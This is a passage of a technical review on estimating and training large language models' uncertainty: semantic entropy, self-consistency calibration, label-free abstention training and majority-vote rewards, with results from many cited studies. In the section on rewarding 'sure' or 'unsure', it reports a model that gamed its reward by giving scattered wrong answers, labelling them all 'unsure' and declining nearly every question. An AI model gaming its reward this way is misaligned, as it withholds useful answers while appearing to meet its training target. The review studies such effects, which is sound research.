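*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) popularised the method in its current form. The developer samples several answers to a question, groups those with the same meaning, and measures how spread out the answers are across the groups. A language model puts two answers in the same group if it judges that each implies the other in the context of the question. "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. Without the grouping, a model that worded a single answer in ten ways would look uncertain.

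Suppose a model answers a question 20 times and the answers fall into groups of 14, 4 and 2. The largest group's share is 14/20 = 0.7, which is the model's self-consistency. *Semantic entropy* uses all the groups. It multiplies each share by its natural logarithm, adds the results and reverses the sign:

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80.

The entropy is 0 if all 20 answers agree and about 3.0 if all 20 differ. This simpler version only counts answers. Farquhar and colleagues' main version also uses the probability the model assigned to each answer's text, and the two performed similarly.

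The measures can disagree. Groups of 14 and 6 also give a share of 0.7, but the entropy is only 0.61 because the minority answers are less scattered. One advantage of the share is that it runs from 0 to 1, like the threshold τ. A developer who used the share as *p* would release the majority answer at τ = 0.5 and withhold it at τ = 0.75. But 20 samples give only a rough estimate of the share. A model that gives its most common answer 80% of the time in the long run will give it 14 times or fewer in about one in five batches of 20.

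Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to catch *confabulations*, wrong answers that are also arbitrary. For example, a model asked what the drug sotorasib targets sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a different one. With ten samples per question, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks. Entropy without grouping scored 0.69, and P(True) scored 0.70 even though its prompt included some graded examples. Agreement is therefore fairly good at ranking answers, but AUROC does not measure calibration.

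### Why agreement might match accuracy

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer a reason to expect that agreement is sometimes calibrated too. They start with a rule, *B*, that sorts every possible reply to a question into one of a finite number of classes. Here each class is a meaning. The model's probability for a class is the total probability of all the texts in it, and its confidence is the probability of its most likely class, which repeated sampling estimates. The model is calibrated over these classes if, for every value *c*,

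P(the most likely class is right | confidence = *c*) = *c*.

This is ordinary calibration, applied to meanings. Whether it holds can depend on the grouping rule and on the set of questions.

The argument concerns *base models*, which have only learned to predict text. Training lowers their *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the text that actually came next. Nakkiran and colleagues imagine a model that is right on only 60% of the questions on which it is 70% confident. On those questions, it could multiply the probability of every text in its favourite class by 6/7 and of every other text by 4/3. The favourite class would then have a probability of 0.6 and the rest 0.4. The loss would rise by ln(7/6) ≈ 0.154 on the 60% of questions where the favourite is right, and fall by ln(4/3) ≈ 0.288 on the other 40%. On average it would change by

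0.6 × 0.154 − 0.4 × 0.288 ≈ −0.023.

A miscalibrated model therefore leaves an easy improvement unused, and long training should find it.

This also explains how a label-free signal could carry information about the truth. The labels came earlier, during training, when the text that followed each question served as a kind of answer key. The two-worlds argument requires us to assume that this text was usually right and that new questions resemble the ones it answered.

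The model must also be able to predict, from the question alone, how its answers will divide among the classes. It does not have to identify the right class. Because it writes its answer piece by piece, making a Paris-type answer less likely overall means it has to adjust the probability of its first word, which might be "Paris", "It's" or "The".

Nakkiran and colleagues proved some of these steps and conjectured others:

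- They proved that a model is perfectly calibrated over the classes exactly when no rescaling of its favourite class, based only on its confidence, would lower the loss. A more general theorem covers models that are close to calibrated.
- They assume that base models leave almost no easily learned improvement unused. Earlier theoretical work supports a weaker version of this.
- They proved that a small circuit could carry out the rescaling if it had the model's running confidence in its favourite class as an input. This shows that the adjustment is simple to represent, but not that training will learn it.

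The full chain, from predicting one's own answers to being calibrated, remains a conjecture, and the case for it rests largely on experiments.

### Base models and brief answers

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments on models from several families, including Qwen, Mistral and Llama, ranging from 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2, and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. For each question they sampled 50 answers, in one of three styles: a word or phrase, a full sentence, or a *chain of thought*, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the final answer.

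On all four datasets, nearly all base models that answered in a phrase or a sentence were well calibrated. Size made little difference, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. A model can be calibrated without being accurate, so this does not show that the small models answered many questions correctly.

Models trained further to follow instructions were not reliably calibrated and were typically overconfident. One comparison suggests that preference training is responsible. Nakkiran and colleagues tested three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example replies, and that fine-tuned version after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the replies that raters preferred. The first two were trained with log loss and were fairly well calibrated. The third was much worse calibrated, as the theory allows, since its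 objective no longer rewards matching probabilities to frequencies.

They also tested the condition that a model can predict its own answers. For five Qwen2.5 base models and all three answer styles, they trained a small add-on to give the model's eventual answer to a GSM8K problem immediately, producing each answer as often as the model would. Calibration error was low where the add-on closely matched the model's own answers. Most of the poorly calibrated cases involved chains of thought, where the add-on predicted the answers badly. This check uses no reference answers, so a developer could run it on questions that have none, but it would not test whether those questions resemble the training text.

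### The problem with hard problems

Reasoning helps most when a model could not have answered immediately. But the theory predicts calibration only when the model can foresee its answers, so it gives no reason to expect calibration on difficult problems, where people most want to use reasoning and have the most trouble checking the result.

In the experiments, chain-of-thought reasoning made models miscalibrated on mathematics, sometimes underconfident and sometimes overconfident. Base models became underconfident. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right but often led the others by only a small margin, so a developer using its share of the answers as *p* would have withheld many correct answers. Instruction-tuned models were also underconfident on GSM8K, but overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2. Without an answer key, a developer facing new problems would not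 know whether to raise or lower *p*.

Reasoning can also make a model's wrong answers agree more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared each of two Qwen3 models with its reasoning mode on and off, keeping the weights the same. The study measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. If a model gives six wrong answers, four identical and two unlike any other, 6 of the 15 possible pairs match, so the chance is 0.4. This chance was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five benchmarks). On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the 8-billion-parameter model. The effect persisted when Althoubi compared only problems on which both modes had made at least two errors.

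Reasoning also made errors rarer. Fewer than half of eight answers were right on 37% of problems without reasoning and on 14% with it. Althoubi found that the two effects roughly cancel for majority voting. For abstention, there are fewer errors to catch, but checking for agreement is less likely to reveal those that remain. Reasoning also reversed another signal in the 8-billion-parameter model. A high probability for the words of the answer was associated with right answers when reasoning was off and with wrong ones when it was on.

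*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, 50 per question in each run. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level multiple-choice science test, and AIME, a mathematics competition. The rank correlation between agreement and correctness was always positive, but ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a GPQA question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1's answers agreed with each other more than those of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, but were no more accurate.

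When Ding shuffled the answer options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini kept choosing the same content on only 35% of them, so some of its agreement came from choosing by position. The main data are also weakened by how they were collected. In a graduate course, 53 people used their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions. Ding's smaller rerun with recorded versions again found higher agreement at equal accuracy. Reasoning did not always hurt. When the prompt asked GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step, the error rate among its high-agreement GPQA answers was 28%, compared with 39% without the request.

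Other evidence is more favourable. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) studied 685,000 responses to science and mathematics questions from up to 20 open models. Of four ways to measure confidence in long answers, only agreement on the final answer was well calibrated, although the models were all instruction-tuned or reasoning models. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also reports that agreement tracked accuracy across 36 combinations of reasoning models and datasets. Its method reduces the sampling needed by recording only whether another sample agrees with the answer, then pooling many of these comparisons across different questions.

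Müller and colleagues' measure differs from the one in Nakkiran and colleagues' theory. On multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues had models judge each option separately as correct or incorrect, ten times. The measure therefore gives confidence in a yes-or-no judgement, and on a four-option question "incorrect" is the right judgement for three of the four options. Judging options separately also prevents a model from agreeing with itself merely because it prefers a certain position in the list. These differences may explain why the results look better than Ding's, but the studies also used different models and prompts. Together, the studies show that agreement can remain calibrated when a model reasons, but that a developer can't count on it.

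### Commercial models and open-ended questions

*A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) improves how agreement is measured. The usual method uses the same samples to pick the most common answer and estimate its share, which biases the estimate upwards. For example, if a model gives each of two answers half the time, one will usually lead by chance in a batch of 20, and the leader's share will average about 59%. Wang and colleagues instead pick the answer using half of the samples and measure its share in the other half, which gives the correct average of 50% in this example. When one answer is truly more common, the held-out share is slightly too low on average, because the runner-up sometimes leads in the first half.

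The difference between the two estimates is close to zero when one answer clearly dominates and larger when the leading answers are nearly tied. It can therefore help identify questions that the model answers inconsistently, but not questions to which it repeatedly gives the same wrong answer.

Wang and colleagues sampled 50 answers per question from five commercial models. Their benchmarks included SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions from many fields. The table shows each model's accuracy, along with the expected calibration error of its stated confidence and of its held-out agreement.

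| Model | SimpleQA: accuracy | Error, stated | Error, agreement | HLE: accuracy | Error, stated | Error, agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.6% | 0.52 | 0.18 | 10.1% | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.2% | 0.20 | 0.35 | 20.5% | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.9% | 0.38 | 0.17 | 15.1% | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Grok 4.20 | 22.9% | 0.61 | 0.35 | 6.9% | 0.73 | 0.58 |
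| Mistral Large | 26.0% | 0.60 | 0.51 | 5.3% | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Across all three benchmarks, including PopQA, held-out agreement had the lowest error in 12 of 15 cases, but the errors were still large, especially on HLE. Splitting the samples helped only a little. For GPT-5.4 on HLE, it lowered the error from 0.47 to 0.45. Most of the remaining error is the gap between how often the model repeats an answer and how often that answer is right, which a better estimate of agreement can't close. On SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4.6's average agreement was 0.835, but it got only 48.2% of the questions right.

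Nakkiran and colleagues' base models were well calibrated on the same benchmark. The comparison is loose because the models and prompts differ, but it fits their finding that later training can break calibration. A company with access to its base model could measure agreement among that model's answers instead. This would estimate the probability that the base model's short answer is right, not the probability that the released model's reasoned answer is right.

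### Errors that repetition cannot reveal

Even a perfectly trained base model is calibrated only on questions like those in its training data. Nakkiran and colleagues expect their result to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common human misconceptions. If most of the text on a subject repeats a mistake, the model lowers its loss by repeating it too. For open research problems, the training text contains no settled answer, so training never tests the model's confidence against one. Calibration on solved problems may carry over to open ones, but the argument doesn't imply that it will.

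In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 extra samples for each wrong answer and counted the error as consistent only if all 15 had the same meaning as the original. Larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many consistent errors or slightly more. Consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

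Semantic entropy could not detect consistent errors. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, a set of science questions, its AUROC was 0.88 when the wrong answers were inconsistent and 0.46 when they were consistent. The AUROC can fall below 0.5 because every consistent error comes with full agreement, while some right answers do not. Other methods also did worse on consistent errors, but their scores fell less. P(True) fell from 0.76 to 0.63, and a classifier trained on the model's internal activity and graded answers fell from 0.92 to 0.79.

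Asking in different words may not help either. On 28% of the GPQA questions in Ding's data, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong in every run, although each participant had written their own prompt. Few people ran each question, and some of the reference answers may be mistaken, so the true figure is uncertain. Asking a different model may help more. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made consistent errors.

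### When answers are long

All of these methods depend on deciding which answers mean the same thing, which can be hard even when the answers are short. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some of its answers gave 1 October 1998 and others just 1998. The grouping step treated these as different answers, so the model looked uncertain even though it was right. A question with several right answers causes the same problem.

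When answers are long, the measured agreement can depend on how they are grouped. Suppose a model writes 20 legal memos on the same case, all recommending a settlement but each for different reasons. If memos are grouped only when they agree on every point, each memo forms its own group, and the largest group contains 5% of the memos. If only the recommendation counts, one group contains all of them. Nakkiran and colleagues' definition allows either rule, so a developer has to decide first whether the reasons matter.

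Farquhar and colleagues broke passages into claims rather than comparing whole passages. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and extracted 150 factual claims. A model then wrote questions that each claim would answer. Regenerating each sentence did not work, because one version might describe a person's family and another their career. GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the average semantic entropy over a claim's questions became its score. This score separated true claims from false ones better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was true.

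This method works for biographies because most of their claims don't depend on one another. In a proof or a legal argument, each step may be acceptable even though the conclusion doesn't follow, and scoring each claim separately can miss that. The method also examines only what the model wrote, so a memo that leaves out the decisive precedent could still get a good score on every claim.

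## Teaching a model to report or act on its own uncertainty

Sampling 20 answers to every question takes a lot of compute, and a user who receives only one of them can't tell whether the others differed. A developer can instead measure the model's uncertainty once, on a set of training questions, and train the model to state its uncertainty or to abstain when it is high. The trained model then has to generate only one answer per question. In principle, the developer needs no answer key for the training questions, although some methods described as self-consistency training do use one.

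### From a measurement to a target

The methods share a basic procedure:

1. Collect one or more answers from the model to each training question.
2. Give each answer a label-free score *t* between 0 and 1, such as P(True) or the share of other samples that agree with it.
3. Turn the score into a target. To teach stated confidence, the target is *t* itself or a matching phrase. To teach abstention, choose a cut-off and replace every answer that scores below it with "I'm not sure".
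4. Fine-tune the model on these targets.

For a stated confidence *c* and a target *t*, the simplest loss is (*c* − *t*)². If the model states 90% and *t* is 0.6, the loss is 0.09, and training pulls the stated number towards 60%. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, instead treat the number as text and apply log loss only to the target number, not to the reasoning or the answer. The answers can still change, because the same weights produce them. After this training on GSM8K, Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 41.2% to 56.6%.

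Jang and colleagues call their targets self-consistency labels, but compute them as the share of ten sampled answers that match the reference answer. Their loss could also be used with targets computed without reference answers, though their results do not show how well this would work.

### What the trained model inherits

A model that learns its target *t* perfectly will report *t* even where *t* is wrong. If 90% of samples agree on each answer in a group but only 60% of those answers are right, the trained model will state 90% and be wrong 40% of the time. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* shows that, at any level of reported confidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy is at most the gap between confidence and agreement plus the gap between agreement and accuracy. More unlabelled questions can shrink the gap between confidence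 and agreement, but not the gap between agreement and accuracy.

If training makes a model's average stated confidence equal the average target, its calibration error is at least the difference between the average target and its accuracy. On SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4.6's average agreement exceeded its accuracy by about 35 percentage points, so training it to state that agreement as its confidence would leave a calibration error of at least about 0.35.

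Above that limit, the trained model can be better calibrated than its targets. If it gives the same confidence to answers whose targets were too high and answers whose targets were too low, the errors partly cancel.

### Abstention with and without labels

*Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) compared label-free training with the usual training with labels. The experiments used six Llama and Qwen3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and 700 training questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. Each question's score was the average log-probability the model gave to the tokens in its answer, which requires only one answer per question. The label-free training target was "I'm not sure" for the lowest-scoring questions and the model's own answer, right or wrong, for the rest.

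Asaria and colleagues trained a second version of each model the same way, except that they used an answer key to determine which questions it should decline. They then adjusted the label-free cut-off until both versions answered about the same share of 700 new questions. A separate model graded the answers. The table shows the percentage of answers that were wrong.

| Model | Untrained | Trained with labels | Trained without labels | Coverage without labels |
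| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 70.7% | 40.0% | 38.5% | 19% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4% | 21.1% | 17.1% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.5% | 14.9% | 16.4% | 38% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 75.9% | 31.6% | 28.6% | 8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.0% | 21.8% | 18.5% | 9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.9% | 20.8% | 17.9% | 19% |

Asaria and colleagues detected no difference between the two versions on any model, but the test could easily have missed one. At 8% coverage, Qwen3 1.7B answered only about 56 questions, so its error rate is uncertain by about 12 percentage points in either direction. Similar results would still make sense, because neither version has an answer key for new questions, and Yax and colleagues found that even confidence trained with labels mostly follows the model's consistency.

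Four of the six label-free models have a selective risk below 25%, the break-even point at τ = 0.75, though they decline most questions.

The main weakness is confident errors. Asaria and colleagues report that 36% of all questions received a wrong answer that scored too high for the method to catch. This figure must come from a much more lenient cut-off than the settings in the table, where wrong answers make up only about 2% to 7% of all questions, but they do not specify the cut-off. The training may also reinforce such errors, since the model learns to repeat every high-scoring wrong answer.

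### Learning from two samples per question

Measuring agreement precisely takes many samples per question, but BASC, the method in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, can work with two. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and each answer has a token probability (the probability the model assigns to its own text) of about 0.8. The developer samples a second answer to each question, and 70 of them match the first. A single pair gives little information about its question, but the 100 pairs together show that answers with this score have an average agreement of about 70%.

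In symbols, let *S* be the chance that a new sample matches the answer, *B* the result of one comparison (1 for a match, 0 otherwise) and *U* the answer's initial score. Then

E[*B* | *U*] = E[*S* | *U*].

BASC fits a rising step function to the comparisons and uses it to convert *U* into a confidence. The initial score can be the token probability or the output of a small predictor trained on the model's internal activity. BASC trains a separate calibrator and leaves the language model unchanged.

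The table gives averages over 36 combinations of reasoning models and datasets, with 400 unlabelled questions for calibration in each.

| Source of confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated confidence | 0.268 | 0.635 |
| Token probability | 0.197 | 0.655 |
| BASC on token probability | 0.069 | 0.647 |
| BASC with a trained predictor, two samples | 0.083 | 0.685 |
| Agreement with 100 further samples | 0.090 | 0.836 |
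| The same method trained with an answer key | 0.051 | 0.732 |

BASC is slightly better calibrated than the 100-sample agreement it approximates, but much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Repeated sampling is therefore still the better way to decide which answers to withhold, for developers who can run it. When the calibration questions came from a different language or dataset, the version of BASC with a trained predictor had an average calibration error of 0.110, compared with 0.175 for token probability.

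BASC also has a mathematical guarantee, but only for calibration to agreement. With *n* calibration questions, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to *n*^(−1/6), so halving it could take about 64 times as many questions.

### Why agreement helped in one study and hurt in another

Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* that P(True) was a good training target and that self-consistency was a harmful one. Their method, SECL, trains the model while it is in use. They gave each model a stream of 2,000 questions from four datasets. When a change in the model's output suggested that the type of question had changed, SECL began a round of training on the next 50 questions.

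Small models tend to reply "True" to almost any proposed answer, so SECL compares P(True) for the model's answer with P(True) for several alternatives. The target is

exp(P(True) of the answer / *T*) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all the candidates,

where *T* is an adjustable setting called the temperature. If the model finds its answer and four alternatives equally plausible, the target is 0.2. Because the target can be wrong on any one question, SECL moves towards it in small steps. It limits the difference between stated confidence and target to 0.15, then moves halfway. If the model states 0.9 and the target is 0.3, the training step aims for 0.825.

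Calibration error fell on all four models in the main test, from 0.170 to 0.050 on Llama 3.2 3B. The benefit for abstention is less clear. AUROC rose from 0.510 to 0.587 on Llama 3.2 3B, well below the P(True) target's 0.694. It fell on the other three models, in one case to 0.521, which is close to chance.

When Hedna and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B using agreement among ten samples as the target, its calibration error rose to 0.432. They attribute this to error inherited from the agreement scores, but those scores had a calibration error of only 0.093 before training. The average in the BASC experiments was almost the same, at 0.090, but training on agreement had a different result there.

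Overconfidence alone cannot explain the result either. The model answered 56.4% of the questions correctly, and the highest confidence SECL can report is 0.95, so reporting 0.95 every time would have given an error of 0.386. The actual error was 0.432, so the model must also have given some answers too little confidence. Its worse-than-chance AUROC of 0.443 suggests the same.

One possible cause is that SECL set the target to the share of samples with the most common answer, even if the model's actual answer was different. If seven of ten samples are B and the model answers C, the target for C is 0.7. BASC would instead measure how many samples agree with C. SECL also updated the model's weights using settings chosen for P(True), whereas BASC checked its scores against agreement on separate questions. Leaving out that check roughly doubled BASC's error.

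The two studies also used different models and tasks. BASC used reasoning models and questions with free-form answers. SECL used a small instruction-tuned model, mostly on multiple-choice questions, a quarter of them about common misconceptions. These differences probably matter less, since agreement was about equally well calibrated in both studies. Nobody has yet trained the same model both ways, and Hedna and colleagues tried the agreement target on only one model.

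Other experiments suggest that the target's construction matters. *SAGE* (Shi, Zhang and Ye, 2026) compared several label-free targets using the same training method. Measures based on general similarity of meaning can treat "52" and "53", or options A and B, as nearly the same answer. *SAGE*'s own target combines similarity of meaning with a check on whether the final answers match. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, the more confident half of the model's answers were 57% accurate after training with this target and 18% after training with semantic entropy. The difference was smaller on TriviaQA (65% and 54%) and almost disappeared on MATH-500 (74% and 72%).

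### Training needs examples of low confidence

A model cannot learn to express doubt if its training examples contain almost none. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) preregistered a plan to train Gemma 3 4B, which gave near-maximum confidence to 97.7% of its answers. He sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and set a confidence target for each question, ranging from 5% if no answers were right to 95% if all were. Like Jang and colleagues, he called this self-consistency, although counting right answers requires an answer key.

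To avoid teaching the model false answers, the training set included only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was correct. Most of these had confidence targets close to 95%, so the model learned to state high confidence regardless of the question. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%, so the study ended, as its plan required.

In an unplanned follow-up, Cacioli trained the model on all 2,000 questions, and AUROC reached 0.774. The model now stated either 5% or 95% confidence almost every time. Answers at 5% were right 22.3% of the time and those at 95% were right 77.1%, so the ranking was useful but the probabilities were too extreme.

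A label-free version that set confidence targets by agreement among samples would have a related problem. On 729 questions, none of the ten samples was right, so these questions got the lowest target under the answer key. Under agreement, any of them on which the model repeated the same wrong answer would get the highest target, and consistent errors would become training examples of high confidence.

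### Rewarding a correct "sure" or "unsure"

Reinforcement learning can also use agreement among a model's answers as a target. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) had a model answer each question ten times and mark each answer "sure" or "unsure". They then grouped the answers by meaning. An answer in a group of five or more earned a point if marked "sure", and an answer in a smaller group earned a point if marked "unsure".

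If ten answers to a question fall into groups of seven, two and one, the model should mark the seven in the largest group "sure" and the other three "unsure". Semantic entropy gives the whole question a single score, so it cannot distinguish the majority answer from the outliers.

An and Xu trained models on Pararel, a set of fill-in-the-blank facts, and tested them on Pararel and other datasets. They used a score out of 100 that is high only if a model keeps answering questions it knew before training and declines those it got wrong. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B scored 81.1 with their method, compared with 72.0 for reinforcement learning with semantic entropy and 54.4 for R-Tuning. On Pararel, R-Tuning did better, scoring 82.7 compared with 76.6 for their method.

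These results depend on labels, because An and Xu added a reward for matching the reference answer. When they removed it, the model declined almost every question. It could earn the full reward by giving scattered wrong answers and calling them all "unsure". The other methods in this section take their targets from a fixed model or an unchanged copy of it, but An and Xu sample from the model as it trains, so it can change its answers to make the target easier to meet.

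### Hedging the claims in a long answer

A long answer can contain both solid and doubtful claims, so declining to answer discards the solid ones too. A model could instead hedge each claim according to how consistently its sampled answers support that claim.

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, teach a model to express its uncertainty without using labels. They split each sampled response into assertions and define confidence in an assertion as the share of other samples that do not contradict it. They then add a phrase that people tend to associate with that probability. With ten samples, an assertion that six of the other nine do not contradict gets a confidence of 0.67 and is marked "likely". An assertion with confidence above 0.9 is marked "certain". They then fine-tune the model on the rewritten responses.

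Training OLMo 2 13B on PopQA raised the match between its hedges and its own uncertainty from 0.52 to 0.78, on a scale where 0.5 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. Asking for hedges in the prompt raised the score only to 0.58. The trained model also scored 0.77 on TriviaQA, but its accuracy across three datasets fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that current leading models score about 0.5 to 0.7 on this measure. The measure doesn't account for whether answers are correct, so a model that consistently gives the same wrong answer and calls it "certain" gets a perfect score for that answer.

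The procedure allows for any number of assertions, but Eikema and colleagues tested it on short answers, at least 98% of which contained only one. Long answers add a difficulty, because samples differ in what they mention. *IUQ* (2026) starts from the share of sampled responses that imply a claim:

*S*(claim) = (number of samples that imply the claim) ÷ (number of samples).

Suppose a sampled biography says that a chemist won a certain prize. Of ten other samples, three agree, one says she never won it, and six do not discuss it. The claim scores 0.3 by this formula, but 0.9 by Eikema and colleagues' measure, which counts only contradictions. The formula gives a low score to true details that few samples include, while their measure can give a high score to an invented detail because no other sample mentions it. Farquhar and colleagues' method avoids this problem by asking the model a separate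 question about each claim.

*IUQ* also increases the uncertainty of claims that come after ones the model's own knowledge contradicts, because errors can spread. For example, if a biography gives someone the wrong profession, later claims about their career may be based on that mistake. *SeSE* (2025) instead builds a network linking each claim to the sampled responses that imply it, and gives lower uncertainty to claims in the densely connected core. A true detail that few responses mention would still get higher uncertainty.

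*DECK* (2026) proposes measuring both the consistency of each claim and the probability of the words that express it. It leaves open how to match claims between samples that phrase or order them differently, and how to compare probabilities when different words express the same claim. Its experiments cover only short answers.

Some researchers have trained models to express uncertainty in long answers, but they relied on outside evidence to judge the claims. In *LoGU* (2024), a second model checks each claim against retrieved passages and rewrites selected claims as uncertain. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) trains a model to reason claim by claim and state its confidence in each one, aligning that confidence with labels for whether the claim is correct. A developer could replace those labels with agreement across sampled answers, but would first have to decide how to treat claims that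 most of the answers do not mention.

### Where the cut-off comes from

To abstain, a model needs a cut-off as well as a score, and methods that otherwise avoid labels often use them at this step. Asaria and colleagues chose their cut-off to match the coverage of the model trained with labels. Hedna and colleagues say they chose SECL's temperature in preliminary runs. For each model, it is the value with the lowest calibration error in their tests, and computing that error requires an answer key. For Llama 3.2 3B, changing the temperature from 0.7 to 1.5 raises the target's error from 0.065 to 0.169, about the same as the untrained model's. On Qwen2.5-3B, P(True) was worse calibrated than stated confidence at every temperature they tried, which they would not have known without labels.

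Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained a model to state the probability that its answer was correct. They measured agreement among the model's sampled answers, used labels to find how often answers with that much agreement were right, and trained the model to state that frequency. GPT-4.1 mini's calibration error on GSM8K fell from 0.75 to 0.04, with smaller gains in subjects outside the training data. They also trained models to say which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. This target needs no labels, since it is the question with more agreement. But learning to compare questions did not reliably improve the probabilities the models stated, so it does not supply a cut-off for abstaining.

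With enough labels, a developer can set the cut-off to meet a chosen error rate. Conformal methods aim to do this by using graded examples to decide which claims to keep. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) applies one to long answers, using 300 answers in each of eight categories and labels from GPT-4o. Any guarantee therefore depends on the accuracy of GPT-4o's grading. The paper also reports that reliable estimates require several hundred answers per category.

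Without labels, a developer can still set the coverage, for example by declining the 40% of questions with the least agreement. This limits how many answers people have to check, but leaves the selective risk unknown. A developer can also treat agreement as a probability, but An and Xu's cut-off of five samples out of ten corresponds to τ = 0.5 only if half of the answers with 50% agreement are right.

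Where experts can grade some of the answers, even a small sample helps. If they check 100 randomly chosen answers that the model released and find 80 right, the true share is probably between about 72% and 88%, which would support a threshold of 0.5 but not 0.75. If they check 400 and again find 80% right, the range narrows to about 76% to 84%, just enough for 0.75. This shows only that the released answers meet the threshold on average, and those closest to the cut-off may still fall below it. For open conjectures, where experts cannot grade even a sample, the developer has to use a cut-off set on other questions or assume that agreement indicates correctness equally well on these.

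## What happens when agreement itself is rewarded

The methods above mostly teach a model to report how well its answers agree, and changing the answers does not increase its reward. A developer can also reward the answers themselves for agreeing, usually to make a model more accurate on questions that have no answer key. Agreement then rises because training rewards it, which makes it much weaker evidence that the answers are right.

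### Majority votes as rewards

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang et al., 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the same questions it has to answer. The model writes 64 solutions to each question, and a program extracts the final answers and treats the most common one as correct. A solution earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches that one and 0 otherwise. GRPO, the algorithm behind TruthRL, updates the model using 32 of the solutions, and the updated model writes the solutions for the next round.

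On the 2024 AIME competition problems, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's single answers from 12.9% to 40.2%. On MATH-500, its accuracy rose from 46.7% to 83.4%, close to what the same model achieved when trained on the test questions with their answer key. Llama 3.1 8B also improved on MATH-500, from 48.6% to 63.7%. Gains were much smaller on the science questions of GPQA, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B got slightly worse on them. Zuo and colleagues measured the accuracy of single answers and of majority votes, but not calibration.

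They also explain how training can work when the majority vote is often wrong. At the start of training on AIME, 37% of the majority answers were right, but 92% of the rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers varied so much that most didn't match the wrong majority answer and correctly received a reward of 0.

Even when 92% of rewards are correct, the model can still be rewarded for wrong answers. Suppose ten solutions contain one right answer, two identical wrong answers and seven other wrong answers, all different. The seven correctly earn 0, so seven of the ten rewards are correct. But the right answer also earns 0, and only the repeated wrong answer earns a positive reward.

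### Why the answers converge

Let *f* be the share of answers in a group that match the majority answer. The rewards are all 1 or 0, so their average is *f* and their standard deviation is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives

supporter: (1 − *f*) / √(*f*(1 − *f*)) = √((1 − *f*)/*f*)

dissenter: −*f* / √(*f*(1 − *f*)) = −√(*f*/(1 − *f*)).

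A positive result makes an answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. For a group of eight answers, the values are:

| Answers that agree | Each supporter | Each dissenter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 of 8 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 6 of 8 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | – |

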